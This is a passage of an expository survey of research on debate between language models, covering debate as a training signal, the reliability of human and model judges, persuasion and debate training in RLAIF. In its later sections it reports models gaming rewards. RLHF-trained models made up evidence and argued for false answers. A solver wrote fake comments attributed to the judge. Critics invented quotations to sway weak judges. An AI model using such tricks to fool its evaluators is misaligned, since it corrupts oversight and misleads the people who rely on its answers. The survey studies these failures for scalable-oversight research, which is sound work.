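Argument failed in some of the debates. One question asked for the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in the film *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*. The models had to remember the line and couldn't work it out by reasoning, so they talked past one another. On other questions, a mistaken majority led a model that had been right to a wrong answer. A few times, Qwen3 Coder even persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was a Qwen model, although the debate record plainly identified Mistral Large by name.

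Debate between different models doesn't always help either. Four different models with 1 to 3 billion parameters tended to get worse as they debated. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) found in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* that mixed groups beat groups of copies of one model when the members were about equally accurate. When one member was much stronger, the group's result moved towards that member's answer.

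The thesis is best read as a promising pilot. Pecher acknowledges that it used at most 100 questions and three repetitions per condition, with no tests of statistical significance. The result for identical models is the most useful because it fits both the theory and the earlier failures of debate between copies of the same model.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Models can also become worse at judging their own position during a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model gave a private estimate of its chance of winning.

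The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by claiming at least a 75% chance of victory. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%, but in these debates they added up to at least 150%.

The models were overconfident at the start, and their rising confidence shows that they also updated badly. A sound reasoner cannot expect a debate to make her more confident, because if she did, she should be more confident already. She may gain confidence when her opponent argues badly, but the opponent should then usually lose some. Averaged across both sides of many debates, confidence should be 50% at every stage. These models started 23 points above that, so what they read should have lowered their confidence on average.

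Each model stated its confidence after writing its latest speech but before reading its opponent's, so the two sides knew slightly different things. Two sound reasoners in that position could occasionally both think they were ahead. But each should also have expected a strong speech from the other side, so the difference in information cannot explain an average confidence of 83%.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Although the models were told that their opponents were equally capable, their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. No debate in that group ended with both sides above 75%, so the reminder prevented the most severe mutual overconfidence.

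Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. The models in the experiment are also no longer current, and they were estimating their chance of winning, not the chance that the policy is good. A lawyer can overrate her chances in court and still know that her client is guilty. Still, a debater who grows more confident whatever the other side says is not learning much from the exchange.

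### Rewarding agreement

Models that have no side to defend can instead give in too easily. Srivastava and colleagues found that in ordinary discussions, models often gave up a right answer when another model confidently stated a wrong one. They call this sycophancy, and its rate averaged above 28% in smaller models. Their improved prompt tells each model to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticize two others, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems, the prompt cut the rate from 28% to 13% and raised the accuracy of three-model debates by 3.7 percentage points.

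They then used these debates for training:

1. The model and several partners debate each question until they agree or reach a limit on rounds, in which case a majority vote decides.
2. The model answers the same question alone eight times.
3. Each of these answers earns 2 points if it matches the result of the debate, up to half a point for correct formatting and up to half a point for being short. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the model.
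4. The trained model takes the place of its earlier version, and the cycle can start again.

The reward comes from agreement, without an answer key. For six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, one cycle raised accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 8.9 points when each model worked alone. The smallest model rose from 42.0% to 55.9%. The trained models also beat three-model debates among the untrained ones by an average of 2.4 points. A second cycle added little and sometimes did harm.

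The arguments play a smaller part in this method than its name suggests. The procedure extracts useful reasoning steps from each debate, but the published reward formula depends only on whether the model reached the same answer as the group. The debate can therefore help only if it settles on better answers than a vote would. The main experiments compare the trained model with its original version and with live debates, but not with a model trained the same way on votes.

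Another of the team's results suggests that debate was not the only source of the gains. Three models scored 4.4 points lower on average when they trained only on questions that led to debate than when they also trained on those where all the models agreed at once. Part of the difference may come from having fewer questions, but the undisputed answers were evidently useful for training.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison with votes. Three copies of a model answer each of 1,500 questions, read one another's answers and answer again. A program finds the most common second answer and separates the responses that reached it from those that didn't. In the most successful versions of the method, training then makes the model more likely to produce the majority's responses and less likely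 to produce the minority's. The copies' earlier answers stay in the prompt, so the model also practises responding to them.

This reward is also based on agreement, so it can reinforce a wrong answer. In one problem, a car uses 4 gallons to travel 100 miles, and the task is to work out how far it can go on a 12-gallon tank. One copy correctly answered 300 miles, but the other two settled on 48, so training on that debate would have rewarded the mistake. Majority answers were usually right, however. In a sample of 742 problems, they were correct 68% of the time, compared with 28% for minority answers.

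After training, Llama with 8 billion parameters, working alone, improved from 22.9% to 46.0% on competition mathematics and from 57.9% to 77.4% on grade-school problems. Some of this gain came from learning to finish within the experiments' limit of 256 tokens per answer, which many untrained models reached before giving a conclusion. One small untrained Qwen model scored 0.5% on a four-option science test, where guessing would give 25%, mostly because it failed to give a readable answer. Samanta and colleagues report that gains remained when they removed the limit.

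Training on debates raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across four models and two mathematics tests, compared with 5.7 points when the same training method was applied to a vote over the copies' first answers. But the debates used two answers from each copy and the vote used only one, so a vote over six first answers might have closed some of the gap.

Other comparisons in the paper help show what the exchange contributed. The table gives averages over the same models and tests, all with the same training method.

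| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the vote after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 52.0% |
| Debate majority, with the other copies' answers in the prompt | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Debate majority, without the other copies' answers | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Correct answers from a key | 49.1% | 62.0% |

Reading the other copies' arguments during training did not affect how well a model later worked alone, though it made a small difference in debates, where the model has to use other answers. The debates could still have indirectly helped the model work alone by producing better texts to learn from.

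It is also odd that training on correct answers worked no better than training on the majority's guesses, about a third of which were wrong. Perhaps much of what the models learned was how to write a short, orderly solution, which they could learn from either kind of label. If so, we can infer little from these gains about whether debate teaches models to judge reasons.

### Adding correct answers

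*Learning from Self-Debate* describes a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which combines debate with an answer key. A model answers a mathematics question eight times, and each answer scores +1 if it matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. The program discards questions on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong. For the rest, it puts two of the answers into a new prompt and asks the model to consider both and answer again, up to eight times. It scores these new answers against the key too, and trains the model on both sets.

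The researchers either chose the two answers at random or used the two most common ones. They shuffled the order so that the model couldn't learn to pick whichever came first. The comparison model had the same kind of reinforcement learning with checked answers, but not the second stage.

When the models worked alone, the version with rival answers raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 30.8% to 32.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 51.1% to 52.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 52.7% to 56.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Random pairs did slightly worse than rival answers for all three models, and they reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 50.6%. Random pairs often agree, so this fits the theory that disagreement matters. But most of these differences are small, and two of the tests have only 30 problems each.

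Debates improved more. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a discussion among five ordinary copies scored 0.6 points below their initial vote. After the new training, the discussion scored 4.9 points above the initial vote, reaching 61.6%. In terms of the urn model, the training seems to have increased δ.

It is less certain that debate training beats sampling more answers. Three trained copies of Qwen3 4B that debated for one round were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 54.2% for a vote over five separate answers from the same model. Training therefore raised debate to about the same accuracy as voting with a similar number of answers, whereas debate had scored lower before training. Debates among five copies scored higher, at 57.7%, but used ten answers.

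The training has a similar imbalance. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrote up to 16 scored answers per question, eight of them in the second stage, while the comparison model apparently wrote eight. The main results don't show what eight more ordinary attempts would have achieved. The opponent is also a fixed text that cannot reply. The model practises choosing between two conflicting solutions, and its choice is checked against an answer key. This is useful practice in judging reasons, but the results support combining exchange with checked answers more than they support debate alone.

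### Learning when to rely on a partner

None of this training on mathematics required a model to decide whether to trust a source. *Don't Lie to Your Friends* (2025), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, comes closer with a method called collaborative self-play. Small groups of models answer questions together, and the members can search different collections of documents. The whole group earns a reward for a correct answer, and a larger one if it used little effort.

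Suppose one model can search laboratory records, another can search old newspapers, and a third must identify what was in the town well in June. If the newspaper model finds nothing relevant but gives a confident answer, it may mislead the third model, and the whole group may lose its reward. If it expresses uncertainty, the third model can rely on the laboratory records. The reward therefore encourages models to express uncertainty when they lack evidence, even though nobody has written examples of when to do so. Such examples would be hard to write because they depend on what information a particular model has.

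Eisenstein and colleagues report that the benefits carried over when a model worked alone. It became better at deciding when to search and when to decline to answer. These skills are closer to sound evidential reasoning than the mathematics results are. The models acquired them through cooperation, without any of them arguing for a side.

The partners may not have been necessary, since the reward still depended on correct answers. Sun and colleagues trained a single model to state accurate probabilities by scoring those probabilities directly. Researchers could similarly score the confidence of a single model with several search tools and penalize each unnecessary search. If that model learned equally well, the conversation would only have been a convenient way to deliver the feedback.

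Models can also teach one another without such feedback. In *Social Learning* (2023), Amirkeivan Mohtashami and colleagues had teacher models write instructions or invented examples for a student model, to pass on a skill without revealing private data. The student did about as well as it did with the original material. This method passes on what the teacher has already learned, including its mistakes, because the student has no way to question them.

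### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

In the debates so far, some models hold on to a position too firmly and others give it up too easily. Training against one fault can make the other worse. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal showed that models trained only to resist persuasion became bad at accepting corrections, while those trained only to accept it became easier to mislead.

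The researchers trained models on both cases where they should stand firm and cases where they should give in. They had small models hold branching conversations, in which a model might stand firm in one branch and give in to its partner in another. Training then favoured the responses that led towards correct answers. Conversations between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were good enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

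The trained models resisted misinformation better and were less likely to abandon a right answer when challenged. Before training, the result of a discussion between a strong model and a weak one depended heavily on which spoke first. After training, the strong model more consistently improved the weak one's performance.

Arguing with another model lets a model practise responding to pressure, which extra attempts at the question do not. But persuasion counts as good here when it leads to the correct answer, so a model could do well by giving in whenever its partner's answer seems familiar, without judging the argument. Researchers could test for this by giving the model weak arguments for true answers and strong arguments for false ones.

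## Whether judges reward the better evidence

Most training that used arguments between models also relied on an answer key. Without one, a judge has to decide which side argued better, and the verdict becomes the reward. Suppose two models debate whether a factory contaminated a well. One cites a laboratory's soil test, and the other cites forty anonymous posts. If the judge finds the posts more convincing, training will make both models more likely to collect posts. Training on verdicts therefore teaches sound use of evidence only to the extent that the judge favors the side with better evidence. Lechner and colleagues proved that a single wrong verdict can cause a learner to make several mistakes.

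Researchers usually compare debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answers without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser. The adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time. Debate should therefore beat this form of consultancy fairly easily.

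### Passages that the judge cannot see

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the first debate experiments, which used questions about long passages of text and had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 argued instead. Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with language models in 2024. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not.

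Kenton and colleagues tested how much the hidden passage mattered. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate nine sets of questions before judges that were equally strong or weaker. In three of the sets, only the debaters could see an article that contained the answer, and a tool confirmed that their quotations were genuine. On these sets, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than without help, and every judge did better still when it read the article itself. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

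Much of debate's early success therefore came from giving judges quotations they needed. That is useful because real judges often lack information, but it doesn't show that debate helps judges weigh evidence they already have.

Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that argued for the answer they chose, as a real adviser would. Judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the same model faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the questions without a hidden article, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

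### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge with a strong opinion may favour whichever side agrees with it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied this with claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The judges rated 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, using relevant sources, and in others one copy argued for one side.

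| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report a 15-point advantage for debate among mainstream judges, who were 71.1% accurate with debate and 55.9% accurate with the adviser. About half of that gap arose because the adviser made those judges less accurate.

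In the sessions with one adviser, judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them, but they also gave up the right answer 51% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. They were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when the adviser was right, so a switch is weak evidence for the adviser's claim.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.335 after hearing one adviser and 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%.

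The study is weaker evidence about overcoming strong beliefs than its design suggests. Before any help, sceptics were nearly as accurate as people with mainstream views, so people's general opinions of the disease apparently had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. The human judges also saw only the COVID-19 claims. Rahman and colleagues used only models to judge the claims about climate change.

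In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) linked general and particular beliefs more closely. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. A false belief about the whole topic made the false claim in each pair more attractive. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will more readily accept that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half the participants held the false general belief.

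In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns, with at most 100 words per turn. The experiments used a between-subjects design in which each of the 507 participants judged only one claim or debate, so an earlier debate could not influence a later verdict, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges sat through almost nine debates each on average.

People who read a debate about the claim they were judging improved in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser. A third group read a debate about one claim and then judged a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference could be due to chance.

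The true benefit is probably smaller than 16 points. With half the participants misinformed, a typical group should start near 50%, and the debate group seems to have started at 41% by chance. People who simply guessed twice would move back towards 50% without learning anything. Judging from the percentages, this group had about 90 members, too few for a final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Another group, who read debates before discussing them with others, started at 52.0% and reached 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but it suggests that the benefit was more than a return to 50%.

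Even if the improvement is real, these verdicts would make a poor training reward, because a judge who is right 57.6% of the time rewards the wrong side in more than two debates out of five.

### An adviser that is usually right

In practice, a judge often knows that a model is reliable and already knows its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model after learning that it was right most of the time. The model was right on three of each person's four questions.

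The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They showed some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, multiplying their odds for its answer by an average of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at even odds and knew only that the model was right 75% of the time should have multiplied them by 3 in both cases.

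Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer afterwards and were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' result that hearing the other side helps judges reject wrong answers but can make them doubt right ones, so its benefit depends on how often the model is wrong.

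In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would explain this if participants looked mainly for evidence that supported the answers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment from 2022 in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who questioned the model more than once were less likely to be right. Many participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

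### Models as judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers want to use models as judges. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their debates. The table shows the results when the researchers did not assign the models any beliefs.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
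| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew the answers, so the debates could add little. Gemma's result is more worrying because its accuracy fell from fairly good to the level of guessing after it read a true argument alongside a false one. If such a judge provided the reward, training could undo knowledge that the debaters already had.

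Carro and colleagues told the judge models to adopt true or false general beliefs so that they would have more to learn. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT-5.2's barely changed. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, because some weaker models did correct their judgments. The researchers also told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the evidence.

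Rahman and colleagues got better results from a similar method. They gave copies of GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These copies judged correctly in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. It is unclear why adopting a person's opinions should make a model a better judge, and Carro and colleagues did not find a similar advantage.

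### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied tasks where the judge can see everything the debaters see. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it had rejected, so this baseline was harder for debate to beat than one where the model must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

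The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well just by approving everything. For one kind of answer, such as wrong ones, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, FP is the number of right answers it rejects, and FN is the number of wrong answers it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for right answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its score for wrong answers is zero. A judge that rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

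The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 and how often the judge checked the claims for itself. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
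| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, judged by gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. The changes in the last two pairings could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful critic. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, or it has no knowledge to pass on. Second, the judge must test the critic's claims rather than summarize them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

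*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure. One program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. It rejected totals below n, but it should have rejected any total below 2n − 1, the smallest possible. Working alone, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

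In the failed case, a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss 20B, wrote a neat table of checks in which the program treated zero as a special case, though the program contained no such instruction. The judge confidently dismissed the objection because of this invented evidence.

In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced how often judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more right ones. Approving wrong answers is the more important error to prevent in training, since it rewards the reasoning behind them. Elasky and colleagues report that a second adviser did not help judges as much as the critic did on programming tasks, so extra text alone does not explain the gain there. They did not run this check on the logic puzzles.

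The two conditions are plausible, but five pairings cannot establish them. In each pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference.

An independent check was useful here, but rebuttals made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate at least 94% of the time. The judges' macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge matters more when the critic might be trying to mislead, which these critics had no reason to do.

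### Panels of judges

Several judges might make fewer mistakes than one, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of people in small groups. The accuracy of a simple vote rose from 43% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards, and that of a vote weighted by each person's confidence rose from 46% to 65%. Individuals in the group that went on to discuss the debates reached 63%, about the same as the simple vote and only slightly below the weighted vote.

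The discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This is disappointing for the argumentative theory, but the questions may explain it. One person can't demonstrate to the others what happened to supersonic aircraft without looking it up, whereas the answers to Trouche and colleagues' puzzles can be demonstrated on the spot.

Discussion did more harm when the judges were copies of one model. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, assigning true beliefs to some and false beliefs to others. When the panels had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority usually gave in, and being right did not make them less likely to do so. When agreement was not required, 26% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 18% of those with the wrong answer.

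Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% accuracy during discussion. That fits Pecher's finding that identical models gain nothing from debate. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of variety helped. Larger panels were no more accurate than small ones.

### What training on human approval rewards

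Many chatbots have already trained on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot trains to get high predicted ratings. Unlike in debate, no opponent points out flaws in an answer before people rate it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what RLHF rewards by training one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged 250 answers to each task from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program. For the passages, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers.

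| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up by 18.3 points |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. With the first reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance. Nobody had trained either model to deceive, but according to the judges' comments, the model trained with this reward selected favourable evidence or made it up, and built consistent arguments for false answers. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests that judges tended to try.

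The model got better at looking as if it used evidence well, which is the failure that makes verdicts dangerous as a reward. But the conditions made it likely. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, far too long to read carefully in three minutes. In the programming task, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from human judgments. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how their judges worked. The programming result is therefore as much a warning about weak automatic checks as about human approval.

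Later work suggests that an opponent can reduce the problem. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment led judges to approve fewer wrong answers, but the models they criticized had not been trained to please the judges. A model with that training may also be better at answering its critics.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

If false evidence easily persuades people, a reward for persuasion will favour it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion in nearly 77,000 British adults, who each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

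Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

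Providing information persuaded people more than other tactics did. Models told to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. Across the tactics, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information.

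The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence but could not tell how much of it was true. A model trained to persuade them could therefore gain by adding doubtful facts, like the debater with forty posts about the well.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) claims in its title that models are already more persuasive than skilled people. If so, having more experienced people argue the other side may not be enough to protect a judge from a persuasive model, and the opponent may have to be another model.

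The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were giving opinions, not trying to decide which claims were true, and they earned nothing for being right. Judges with the time and a reason to check sources might be harder to mislead. The participants also heard only one side, whereas in a debate a good opponent would have told them when a claim was false.

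## Training models to win debates before a judge

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments helped weaker judges, but they had never trained against those judges. Rewarding a critic each time a judge rejects an answer can teach it to fool the judge, as can rewarding a solver each time the judge accepts one. Debate training makes the two compete, in the hope that each will expose the other's tricks and that sound work will become the easiest way to win.

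### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test so far, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, fixed model that could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model judged a stronger one.

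Each debate had four steps:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both texts and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

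Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic at the same time, with different instructions for each role. For comparison, they trained the same starting model without a critic, so that the judge read only the solution. They also trained it with an answer key in place of the judge. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

### Accuracy after the peak

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
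|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed a little under half of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 0.45$$

The 45% figure is rough. Kenton and colleagues did only one run with an answer key, and they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. They also used the key to find the point where each run performed best. This inflates every method's score and may inflate debate's most, since a run that stays near its peak has more chances of a lucky high score.

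More importantly, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The researchers traced this to the judge. They compared its verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

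Suppose 70 of a solver's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.70 and the judge's MCC is 0.76. The solver then learns to write more persuasively, and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The solver is no better at mathematics, but its reward has risen to 0.92 and the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.29. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

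Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked. Someone who trained a model only on a judge's verdicts would see the reward rise, mistake this for progress and keep training past the peak. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is therefore more useful than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy alone would make it.

Without a critic, the solver used crude tricks. It wrote comments and falsely attributed them to the judge or to a critic that did not exist. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all of them did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge shortened its evaluations from about 3,000 words to 500 and checked less carefully.

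These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A model rewarded according to an answer key earned much more on problems it had practised than on new ones, and this gap was smaller when the reward came from a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness may be much the same on every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. If so, the most general skill a model learns from verdicts may be how to please the judge.

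### How the critic won

The critic was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Critics instructed to present the strongest case against the solution came to behave the same way. Rewards also overrode instructions for the solver. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it still reached about its usual peak accuracy, whether or not it was trained with a critic.

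The critic's better tactic was to point out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of votes.

These results depended on keeping the critic brief. It lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, the criticisms grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Accuracy then collapsed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The paper concludes that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. But a word limit also restrains good criticism. A critic might need more than 150 words to show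 that two laboratory reports about the town well rest on the same sample.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before it answered and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, and the solver trained this way nearly matched one trained by debate before the stronger judge. The solver's reply was full of capital letters and accusations, so it isn't clear why it helped, though the judge did pay more attention to the mathematics. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

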